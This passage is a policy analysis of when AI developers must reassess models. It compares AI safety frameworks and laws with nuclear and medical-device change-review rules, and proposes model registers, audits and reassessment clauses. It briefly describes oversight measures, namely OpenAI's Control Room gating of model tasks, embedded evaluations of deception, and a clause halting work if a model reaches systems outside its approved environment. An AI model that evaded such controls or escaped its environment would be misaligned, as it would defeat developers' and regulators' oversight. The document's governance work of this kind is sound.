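1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed since the last report.
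2. The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

The first exception could exclude the case that a fixed date is supposed to catch, in which outsiders have learned to get much more out of a model whose weights and official tools are the same. A developer might argue that such a model has not changed, but the better reading is that its capabilities have changed if people can now do more with it. The Code also requires an update if new developments materially undermine the earlier evaluations, but the developer first has to notice those developments.

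The second exception depends on a launch that may not happen, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. If a developer skipped an update because it expected to launch a new model, then cancelled the launch, it would have no up-to-date report on the old model. The Code doesn't set a new deadline for this case, but the sensible reading is that the update becomes due as soon as the developer cancels the launch.

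The Code is unusual in stating a grace period. A developer can deliver a Model Report or an update to one up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay. If a deliberate change to a model makes an update to the report necessary, however, the developer must finish that update and the full risk assessment behind it before putting the changed model on the market.

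California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks "at least once per year". The review doesn't require new tests of any model. The phrase could mean that no more than 12 months may pass between reviews, or only that each calendar year must contain one. On the second reading, a developer could do one review in January 2026 and the next in December 2027, almost two years later. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The start of that period is easier to establish than the start of Anthropic's 30 days, because changing a document leaves a dated record.

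SB 53 sets a looser schedule for summaries of internal-use assessments. The default is every three months, but a developer can replace it by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing of another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't specify the longest interval that would count as reasonable.

| Rule | What comes due | Time allowed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A public report on models as of the coverage date | Six months at most between reports | Whether a revised report restarts the count |
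| Anthropic's clause on internal models | A public analysis | 30 days after a determination | When Anthropic must make the determination |
| EU Code of Practice | An updated Model Report to the AI Office | Six months, with three exceptions | Whether better outside tools count as a change |
| SB 53, framework review | A review of the developer's policy | "At least once per year" | Calendar year or 12 months |
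| SB 53, internal use | A confidential summary of any assessment | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Which schedule the developer chose |

Of the reports in the table, only Anthropic's have a delivery record that the public can check. Developers send the EU's Model Reports to the AI Office and California's summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Either office could publish the due dates and delivery dates without revealing the documents' contents.

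## How nuclear and medical-device regulators decide which changes need review

AI developers usually decide for themselves whether a change to a model calls for a new assessment. Owners of American nuclear plants and makers of medical devices also make the first decision about their own changes, but they use public criteria and have to keep a record of their reasons, so a government inspector can later repeat the steps and check the decision.

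### The nuclear rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants in the United States. Each licence rests partly on a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and operation and the accidents its owner has analysed. Owners constantly replace equipment and rewrite procedures, and the NRC could not approve every change in advance. Section 50.59 of its regulations (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) therefore specifies when an owner must get a licence amendment before making a change.

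The rule dates from 1962. It used to require approval if a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". By 1996 it was clear that the industry and the NRC interpreted the requirements differently. NRC staff proposed deleting that phrase, adding definitions and letting owners make changes without approval if they increased risk only minimally (NRC, 1999). The NRC published the revised rule in October 1999.

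Plant staff now follow three steps, set out in a guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, that the NRC accepts.

1. They screen the proposed activity. It needs a full evaluation if it affects a function the plant's design relies on, the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work.
2. They evaluate whatever passes the screen against eight criteria, in writing.
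3. They keep the records and report to the NRC.

At US nuclear plants, screening exempts nearly all proposed changes from a full evaluation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reports averages of about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor per year.

An owner must get an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

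1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident the safety report analyses
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analysed accident
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not analyse
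6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not analyse
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from the methods of calculation that the report uses to establish that the plant is safe

The eighth criterion stops an owner from making a change look harmless by calculating its effects differently. Without review, the owner can adjust part of a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and can switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended application. An AI developer can also make a change look harmless by replacing a hard test with an easier one, and a similar clause would make that replacement a reason for review.

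The rule does not define "minimal", but the industry guide gives numbers for some of the criteria. Under the guide, an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident is minimal if it is no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose the current dose is 15 units and the limit is 25. The owner can add up to one unit without approval. If the owner adds the full unit, the gap shrinks to nine, so the next change can add only 0.9. After ten such changes, the dose would be about 21.5.

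The rule treats earlier changes as part of the safety report, so each new change is compared with the updated report. The allowed increase shrinks each time, which keeps the dose below the limit, but the owner in this example would have used almost two-thirds of the original margin without asking the NRC. The guide also sets lower ceilings for particular accidents, which could end this series of changes sooner.

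If the owner decides that a change needs no amendment, it must keep a written evaluation explaining why. It keeps records of plant changes until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes with a summary of each evaluation. NRC inspectors examine a sample of the decisions every three years.

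### San Onofre

Southern California Edison ran two reactors at San Onofre. Each had two steam generators, large heat exchangers that use the reactor's heat to make steam for the turbines. Thousands of thin tubes inside them also help keep radioactive material from escaping. The generators were wearing out, and in 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would replace them under section 50.59. Any related changes to the technical specifications would still need an amendment.

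According to the Inspector General, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under the rule since 1989, without a licence amendment, and six had done so after an amendment. Edison's new generators were the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each was 23.6 tons heavier and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. Edison concluded in its written evaluation that it could make the replacement without an amendment.

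NRC inspectors looked at that evaluation in 2009, as one of 35 items in the sample they take every three years, and agreed with the company. At the national average, two reactors would have produced about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations in three years, so the inspectors could not have looked closely at all of them.

On January 31, 2012, a tube leaked in one of the two newer generators, which had run for 11 months. Eight tubes later failed pressure tests, and inspections found unexpected wear in both reactors' generators. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the NRC blamed vibration caused by design changes. On June 7, 2013, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. The NRC had not finished the work it needed to decide on a restart, according to NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*.

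It was surprisingly hard to determine whether Edison had needed prior approval. In November 2012, an NRC inspection team decided that two changes in Edison's calculation methods had not required an amendment. But it found a minor violation, because the company's written evaluation had not given a correct basis for that conclusion. The team did not decide whether the replacement as a whole had needed prior approval.

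The Inspector General reported in October 2014 that there was "no assurance" that the NRC had reached the right conclusion in 2009. It also criticised the team for accepting a change of method on the grounds that the NRC had approved the new method for "similar" applications at other plants, when the rule requires approval for the "intended" application.

NRC officials gave the Inspector General conflicting answers about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The team's leader and a regional deputy administrator thought it had not, but acknowledged that their sample could have missed something. The acting head of the reactor regulation office said he could not tell because there might be gaps in what Edison had screened. A former regional deputy administrator believed that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The Inspector General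 reported these views without settling the question.

The rule had eight criteria and definitions, and inspectors could read the evaluation Edison had kept. Incomplete records were still part of the problem. NRC specialists who went back to them found changes of method that Edison should have considered for screening but had not listed. Inspectors can easily overlook such omissions because there is no stated reasoning to test. The safety report was also out of date. Regional staff noticed that it left out many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years, so it was not a reliable description of the equipment being replaced.

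The NRC had also neglected its own checks. Its project managers are supposed to review each updated safety report within 90 days. Of the 21 most recent updates that the Inspector General examined in two branches, they had reviewed five on time, seven late but within a year, and nine after more than a year. Only two of those reviews mentioned the changes that owners had made without approval. Two project managers described the work as a low priority.

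Even so, specialists could use the records years after the decision to identify particular calculations and explain what was wrong with Edison's stated reasons. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders had only OpenAI's statement that its experts had agreed no safeguards report was necessary.

Prior approval might not have prevented the leak. The NRC's most serious finding against Edison, in December 2013, was that the company had failed to verify the design's predictions of fluid flow and vibration. One senior manager told the Inspector General that inspections under section 50.59 check whether owners correctly decide if they need approval and are not meant to find design flaws. The NRC (2015) later listed 17 actions to improve its oversight of reactors, including work to better ensure that plants comply with the rule.

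### When a medical device's software changes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The maker needs a new clearance for a major change to the intended use, or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA acknowledges that its staff and manufacturers have sometimes read "major" and "significant" differently. It has published guidance on those words since 1997 and added a separate document for software, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

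The maker first asks whether it intends the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the change probably needs a new clearance. Otherwise, the maker works through a flowchart that can be summarized as five questions.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Probably no new clearance |
| Does it only return the software to the specification of the last cleared device? | Probably no new clearance |
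| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control? | Probably a new clearance |
| Does it create, change or require a control against significant harm? | Probably a new clearance |
| Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | Probably a new clearance |

The FDA ties significant harm to outcomes such as an injury that needs professional medical treatment, permanent impairment or death. The last question leaves "significantly" undefined, but the FDA gives worked examples of how to answer it. In two of them, the answer depends mainly on how the maker sped up a laboratory analyser. If the analyser becomes 20 percent faster because it gives samples less time to react, the maker needs a new clearance, since the change could affect the results. No new clearance is needed if it becomes 5 percent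 faster by moving samples into place more quickly.

Two other examples concern a surgical robot that halts if its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. In the first, the maker reduces false alarms by letting the instrument's tip move further before the robot halts. The maker needs a new clearance because the extra movement exceeds the cleared specification, even though the maker's own analysis finds it safe. In the second, the maker improves the calculation and the tip stays within the specification, so the maker can go on to the next question.

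If a device maker's analysis indicates that a change could have a significant effect, it must apply to the FDA for clearance even if every routine test goes well. If it decides clearance is unnecessary and a test then gives an unexpected result, it should go through the FDA's questions again. The FDA covers significant effects whether or not the maker planned them, while OpenAI's clause on updated models mentions only unexpected gains.

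The FDA's rule for small changes that add up also suits AI models better than the nuclear rule. Each time a maker changes a device, it compares the new version with the most recently cleared one, and it needs a new clearance once the combined effect of the changes is large enough. The nuclear rule updates the baseline after each change and limits further changes with an allowance that shrinks each time. An AI developer would struggle to apply that rule, because it would have to calculate how much of a safety margin each update had used up.

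If the maker decides that a change needs no new clearance, it documents its analysis and keeps it on file, where an FDA investigator can ask to see it. The guidance has no equivalent of the report that nuclear plant owners file every 24 months, so the FDA may not learn of a wrong decision until it inspects the company. When the maker next applies, the FDA expects it to describe earlier changes to anything that the original application would have covered.

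### Approving future changes in advance

A company that often retrains its AI software could need repeated clearances. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a device maker describes future changes and how it will test them. If a later change follows the plan, the maker can introduce it without a new application.

The FDA published its advice for AI-enabled devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version on August 18, 2025. According to the current version, a change control plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

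In February 2020, before the law existed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with the maker's plan for future modifications. The FDA highlighted this use of a plan in its 2021 strategy for AI-based devices.

As a simpler example of a plan, suppose the FDA authorises software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and finds 90 percent of cases. The plan lets the maker retrain the software on images from new scanners. Before each release, the maker must test the new version on 2,000 images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version must find at least 90 percent of cases and raise no more false alarms than the authorised one.

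| What the maker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrains the software, which finds 92 percent of cases with no more false alarms | Can release it under the plan |
| Retrains the software, which finds 87 percent of cases | Cannot release it under the plan |
| Passes the test after replacing the difficult images with easier ones | Has departed from the plan |
| Adds detection of lung cancer | Needs a new submission, because the plan does not include it |

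The 2024 edition explains that a device is generally in breach of federal law if its maker departs from an authorised plan, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. It also recommends that public documents summarise, except for trade secrets, the planned changes, the testing methods and the results a new version must achieve. Doctors could then see in advance what kinds of update to expect.

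A competitor that later uses the device as the basis for its own clearance must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes made under the plan. This prevents a series of planned updates from gradually lowering the standard for other companies.

AI developers could use plans like this for frequent small updates. In a full assessment, a developer might state that it will continue reinforcement learning on programming tasks, name the hacking tests it will run after each round, and set the highest score it will accept without a new assessment. A reviewer could then check each update against the plan without deciding whether its gain was "significant".

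But the FDA reviews a plan before the maker can use it. Under today's safety frameworks, the AI developer would both write and approve the plan, and could set a limit so high that no update would reach it. Outside review of that limit would matter more than review of each update.

### What AI developers could copy

| | Nuclear plants | Medical devices | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved description to compare with | The safety analysis report, with later updates | The most recently cleared device | Results in a system card or risk report, but no approved specification |
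| Record of a decision not to seek review | A written evaluation, summarised for the NRC at least every 24 months | An analysis on file | Anthropic's policy does not expressly require one |
| Inspectors with access | NRC inspectors, every three years | FDA investigators, who can ask for the records | European officials by law, and private evaluators by agreement |

A developer could easily improve its description of an assessed model by listing the model's safeguards, tools, users and test results alongside the hash of its weights. Judging by San Onofre, the developer should update the list whenever it changes something and keep the original, so that reviewers can compare the latest version with the one the developer fully assessed.

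Writing down the reason for each decision not to reassess a model would also take little work. Nuclear plant owners write about five full evaluations per reactor per year, and AI developers might need a similar number for each major model if they had a good screening rule. Reviewers would need a list of the changes that were screened out as well as the full evaluations, because the changes Edison failed to list were the hardest to judge later.

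Access is harder to arrange. The private evaluators who work with OpenAI and Anthropic see a great deal, but only under agreements with the companies they examine. The NRC and the FDA can inspect a company against its wishes. A legal right is not enough by itself, though, since the NRC had the right to examine San Onofre's records but often did not read them. An AI inspector would also need enough staff to trace changes back through training logs, and time to look for decisions missing from the list.

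### Where the comparison fails

Engineers write down what each part of a nuclear plant must do. If someone proposes a new pump, engineers can look up the flow it has to deliver and calculate what would happen if it failed. A language model has no such document. Its developer chooses the training data and methods but has to discover much of what the finished model can do by testing it.

This makes screening much harder. A nuclear engineer can often rule out the need for review by reading the safety report, but an AI developer usually can't tell from its training records alone whether a full assessment is necessary, and has to run at least a short set of tests first.

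The fifth and sixth nuclear criteria would be especially difficult to apply to general-purpose AI models, since they depend on whether a change makes possible an accident or malfunction that the safety report doesn't analyse. This test is reasonable for a machine with a limited number of parts and a documented list of accidents, but a general-purpose model can attempt almost any task people can describe, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could cause harm.

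The difference isn't absolute, since San Onofre had thorough drawings and its owner still learned from a leak that the tubes vibrated too much. The nuclear rule also depends on how the owner originally argued that the plant was safe. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* describes a 2026 NRC guide for plants whose licences rely more heavily on estimated accident probabilities. The guide warns that the section 50.59 criteria "may not readily apply" to these plants and offers another approach.

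AI-enabled medical devices are a closer match, because their makers can't predict the effect of retraining from a drawing either. The FDA deals with this by tying each device to an intended use. The maker of the X-ray software has to show that it detects pneumonia, and can collect enough X-rays to do so. With general-purpose models, the worst risks come from uses the developer never intended, so no single test population or score can establish whether a model is safe. An AI model may also become more dangerous as it gets better at its intended task, whereas a medical device usually becomes safer.

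Under the FDA's software guidance, a maker that cannot estimate the probability that a software failure will cause harm should judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. An AI developer could do the same when it can't predict an update's effects. It would fully assess a change that might affect a model's ability to help build biological weapons, even if staff thought a large gain unlikely, but would not need to do so for a change that could affect only harmless abilities such as writing poetry.

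AI development also moves much faster. Edison began looking into new steam generators in 2001 and started installing the first ones in 2009. An AI company can train and release several models in one year, so an inspection every three years would mostly cover products that no longer exist. A summary every 24 months, like the one nuclear owners submit, would be almost as late. Reviewers would need to see each decision around the time of release, while there was still a chance to correct it.

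## Who decides, and what record an outsider can check

Nuclear plant owners and device makers can be wrong about whether a change needed review, because the answer depends on the change, not on their opinion of it. Some clauses in AI safety frameworks instead make the developer's opinion decisive. For example, Anthropic's trigger for an analysis between Risk Reports includes the words "we determine".

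### When the decision is the condition

Suppose Anthropic releases a model that is in fact far more capable than any it has analysed.

| What Anthropic did | Is an analysis due? | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Determined that the model is significantly more capable | Yes | Whether Anthropic published the analysis |
| Determined that it is not | No | That someone made the decision, if a record exists |
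| Never considered the question | No | At most, that no record exists |

Without the words "we determine", an analysis would be due in all three cases. A fair reader would assume that Anthropic also promises to consider the question for every release and to answer it honestly. If the policy included this promise, an auditor could find a breach in the last case.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, proposes changes to the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic limits this conflict of interest by letting staff report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, requiring that at least one board member receive any complaint about the officer's conduct, and updating the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated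 or not. But an employee who thinks the officer read the word "significantly" too narrowly would have to show that the officer broke the policy by making a judgment call it allows.

Determinations also affect whether outsiders must review a Risk Report. Anthropic guarantees an external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, and its own officers or governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request a review in other cases. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met that threshold, but the determination concerned the company's pace of progress, so it is unclear whether any particular model counts as highly capable as a result.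 This could affect whether the Risk Report due by February 14, 2027, must have an outside reviewer.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination "in cases of ambiguity", so someone else must first notice the ambiguity. If a product team thinks a distilled model is plainly outside the framework, the group may never hear of it. The group's answer also may not be final, because OpenAI's leadership makes "all final decisions" under the framework and can act without the group, and the board can reverse a decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members. The safety reviews OpenAI introduced between stages of development don't clearly change this, since OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

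OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so an auditor with access could examine any case that reached the group. Employees can request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards. OpenAI does not say whether employees can also request rulings on coverage.

### Why developers want discretion

Developers have a good reason to keep some discretion, because nobody yet knows how to write a lasting definition of the abilities that matter most. In February 2026, Anthropic described its threshold for automated AI research as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant faster progress. In July it revised the threshold again to say that steady progress would not count, even if progress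 would have slowed without AI tools, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The tests change too. In 2024, Anthropic found that its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

Discretion can also make a developer more cautious. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. OpenAI did not announce that Astra met the threshold until September 1. A rule that required proof could have delayed the warning by more than three weeks.

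All of this supports using judgment, but developers can still write down what they decided. Staff who can't define "significantly" in advance can record on the day of a release what they compared the model with and why they thought no analysis was needed.

An outsider can then test the judgment. Company accounts also contain estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and auditors check them even though no formula gives the right answer. They examine the data and assumptions that managers used, repeat the calculation, and later compare the estimate with what customers paid. Outsiders could check OpenAI's forecasts in the same way. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. If staff record that an update has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and later tests put it above the indicative score, the forecast was probably too low.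 One such error proves little, but ten in the same direction would show that the company's forecasts were too optimistic to serve as a scope clause.

### A register that includes "not covered"

A developer could start with an inventory of every model trained with more than a stated amount of compute, whether or not it thinks its framework applies. The threshold should be low enough to include models that might prove dangerous, perhaps 10^24 FLOP. The inventory should also include every model derived from a listed one, since a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. For each model, the developer would record a dated determination, the evidence behind it, and the version of the policy in force that day. This invented extract covers four models.

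| Model | Event | Date | Determination | Evidence | Policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-31 | First use by staff | March 3 | Covered | Full assessment dated February 24 | 2.0 |
| M-31b, distilled from M-31 | Public release | April 14 | Not covered | Lower scores than M-31 on every risk test | 2.0 |
| M-34 | First use by staff | May 19 | Not covered | A forecast by two employees | 2.1 |
| M-36 | First use by staff | June 2 | None | None | 2.1 |

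A reviewer could confirm the decision on M-31b from the scores. The decision on M-34 deserves more questions, because nobody had tested the model. For M-36, the policy needs a default rule that a model without a determination counts as covered, because otherwise a developer would be better off not deciding.

The policy version matters because frameworks change quickly. Anthropic put five new versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The May 26 version changed both the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rule for analyses between reports. Two determinations about the same model, one from May 20 and one from June 1, could therefore differ and both be correct. A reviewer who checked an old decision against the current text might wrongly find a breach or miss a real one.

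OpenAI already produces some of the evidence such a register would need. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Those conditions could serve as triggers specific to that model. If OpenAI had written that its justification depended on outside agents completing less than 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, a reviewer could check whether they were still below that level. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It could record each decision not to update, along with the exception it relied on.

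### Finding what the register leaves out

A developer might leave a model out of the inventory by mistake or on purpose, so an auditor should compare the inventory with records that the company keeps for other reasons. OpenAI's Control Room might now provide such a record. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the system gives every research task an identifier, and the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. OpenAI also checks continually for models started outside the system.

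Control Room tracks tasks, and one model may take part in thousands of them. If each task's record also named the checkpoint, an auditor could list every model that had run and check whether each one is in the inventory.

An auditor can also compare compute records with the model inventory. Suppose the chip logs record 4 × 10^26 FLOP of training in one quarter, and the models in the inventory account for 3.7 × 10^26. The remaining 3 × 10^25 could have gone to hundreds of small experiments or to a single model trained with three times the European threshold. The auditor would ask which runs made up the difference.

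An auditor can check a random sample of "not covered" determinations instead of reopening all of them. If a developer has recorded 200 and ten are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 60 has about a 97 percent chance. The register must include the evidence for each determination so that the auditor can recognise a mistake.

### What the public can see

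| Record | Could be public | For an auditor only |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A number for each model, and the product name once it is released | Size, purpose and training methods of unreleased models |
| Determination | The date, the clause and the answer | Minutes of the discussion and the names of junior staff |
| Evidence | Which tests the developer ran, and most results for released models | Hazardous test questions, raw logs and results for unreleased models |
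| Policy version | The full text of every version | Nothing |

Publishing negative determinations has precedent. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research. That decision was about a test result, but a decision about whether a model is covered would reveal less, since it could consist of a date and a clause number.

A developer could object that even a numbered list would let competitors see how many models it is training and when. That is a real drawback, though delaying publication by a few months would reduce it. Anthropic has also accepted similar disclosure in METR's November findings, which refer to three unreleased Anthropic models by number.

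If the developer delays publishing the entries, readers need to know that it didn't rewrite them in the meantime. As with model weights, it can publish a hash of each entry on the day it makes the decision. It should add a long random string to each entry before hashing it, so that a competitor can't guess short entries such as "M-34, not covered" and test each guess against the hash.

### Reviews that the companies arrange

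Anthropic's roughly annual third-party review comes closest to checking whether an assessment was due, but Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Whether a model was significantly more capable looks like a substantive question, so the reviewer would probably have to accept Anthropic's answer. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the results, and its page on the policy listed none as of its May 26, 2026 update. Anthropic found the compliance failures described there in its own review in 2024.

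The external reviews of Risk Reports are more open. Reviewers see a version with few or no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including any disagreements. It asks them to judge the report's information and reasoning, but not whether the report should have covered another model. They could still point out a missing model, since only confidentiality limits what they may publish. METR has already used private information to question Anthropic's view of one threshold, so outsiders can challenge a determination if they can see the evidence. They would need the inventory to challenge a determination about a model they had never heard of.

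In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. OpenAI named its first four groups on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. ITPro reports that OpenAI ties the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Assessors could find that every control works on the models OpenAI covers without examining the others.

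Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception. The passages that thezvi quotes mention a possible second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. That study would be more relevant here, but it would have no results to follow for a model that OpenAI had never tested.

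Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Its members will study models in internal use and could come across one that nobody had assessed, but they may have trouble following up. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. These limits matter more here than in a study of test scores, because the first sign of a missing assessment may be an engineer's passing remark.

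OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo Research also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo asked for a list of internally deployed models and OpenAI refused, Apollo could presumably report the refusal.

Outside reviewers also have limited time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. (The publisher's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Checking a register of a few hundred determinations would be a much smaller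 job, and people could do most of it themselves.

### Audits and inspections under the law

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the strongest powers since August 2026. The AI Act lets it request a provider's documents and other information it needs to judge compliance, and evaluate the model if those are not enough. It can ask whether a risk assessment was due, at least for models offered in Europe. If a developer under the Code of Practice had reused an old assessment because a new model was "similarly safe or safer", the office could request both sets of scores.

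A lawsuit by California's Attorney General under SB 53 can force a company to hand over internal records, but the state would be enforcing the wording of the company's framework. If that framework makes a duty depend on the company's own determination, a company that never made one may have complied with the clause. Such a loophole can matter well beyond one company. GovAI notes that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

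California's auditor registry could help a developer or a regulator find a suitable auditor, but registration alone doesn't give an auditor access to a developer's records or establish which questions the audit must answer.

Illinois SB 315 requires audits from 2028. If the auditor starts with the developer's list of covered models and checks that each has an assessment, the auditor will never examine the models left off the list. An auditor who starts with all the developer's models can ask why some were left off. Even then, "significantly more capable" would hardly be a suitable criterion under the accounting profession's standards, so the auditor might have to limit the opinion to whether the developer made and recorded its determinations.

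A developer that wants people to be able to check its earlier decisions in 2028 has to start keeping records now. By then the employees who made a decision in 2026 may have left, and the company may have replaced the tests they used and deleted the checkpoint.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic proposes that third parties determine which developers must analyse their risks and whether the analyses are adequate. It doesn't propose that they also decide which models need a fresh analysis. A regulator could make that decision too, but it would first need a complete inventory of models, because it can't order an assessment of a model it doesn't know exists.

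## A complete set of definitions, applied to difficult releases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each only partly defined in their frameworks when an assessment is due. A developer could combine their clearest clauses, fill the gaps and fit the result on about one page. The clauses below are an illustration rather than a recommendation, and a developer would have to choose its own numbers.

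### Proposals to build on

In December 2025, nine of the twelve published frontier safety policies covered how often developers evaluate their models, according to METR. Some were vague about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores evaluation frequency as a separate criterion and gives zero to a framework whose developer says only that it will "typically" repeat evaluations as a model nears or completes training.

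The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs light evaluations, which can be automated, at "appropriate trigger points". The developer chooses these points but must describe and justify them in its framework. They can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power the model uses when it runs, or the tools it can use. A worrying result can lead to a full risk assessment, which is required in any case before the model goes on the market.

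METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, suggests that a developer run light evaluations at moments such as these:

- each doubling of effective compute
- the end of each phase of post-training
- before it gives new teams access to the model
- before it gives the model new tools
- before it uses the model for significant internal operations
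- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how companies decide which models to examine closely. Some may exempt models below a compute threshold from the assessment, unless a model has specialised abilities, for example from training mainly on biological sequence data. Companies that train many models may also run quick benchmarks during training and look for departures from the usual pattern of improvement.

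### The clauses

In these clauses, a screening is a short set of automated tests.

1. Covered models. These clauses cover every model that we train with at least 10^24 FLOP, every model that we train mainly on biological sequence data, and every model derived from one of these.
2. Derived models. A model derives from another if we start from the other's weights, merge them into it, or train it on outputs that we generated with the other. Its reference model is the most recent fully assessed model from which it derives, directly or through other models.
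3. Tested version. Each full assessment gives the hash of the weights we tested and lists the tools, safeguards and classes of users it covers. If we change the weights afterwards, we record each step, with the hash before and after it.
4. Stages. Internal use begins when staff first connect a model to our real systems or use its output in our work. External use begins when anyone outside the company first uses the model other than to test it. Open release begins when we let others copy the weights.
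5. Screening. Before each stage, and before we put changed weights or a new tool into use, we run 2,000 short tasks in each area of risk on the model and its reference model, with the same settings. We also check that the listed safeguards work on the version we will use. The first complete run counts. If a score falls by more than ten points, we find the cause and repeat that test.
6. Full assessment. We complete one before going ahead if the model has no reference model, if the screening does not rule out a gain of ten percentage points in some area of risk with 95 percent confidence, or if we will add users or remove safeguards beyond what the last full assessment covered. If a model reaches a system outside its approved environment, we stop work until we have completed one.
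7. Interval. No model stays in use for more than six months after the date on the full assessment it relies on. A new assessment uses current methods, and can cover a whole line of related models if it tests the highest-scoring version in each area of risk. If we are late, we publish the reason by the due date and finish within 15 business days. The next deadline does not move.
8. Record. Before each event in clauses 4 and 5, we record the date, the clause we applied, our answer, the evidence and the version of these clauses in force. If there is no record, a full assessment is due. We keep records for ten years.
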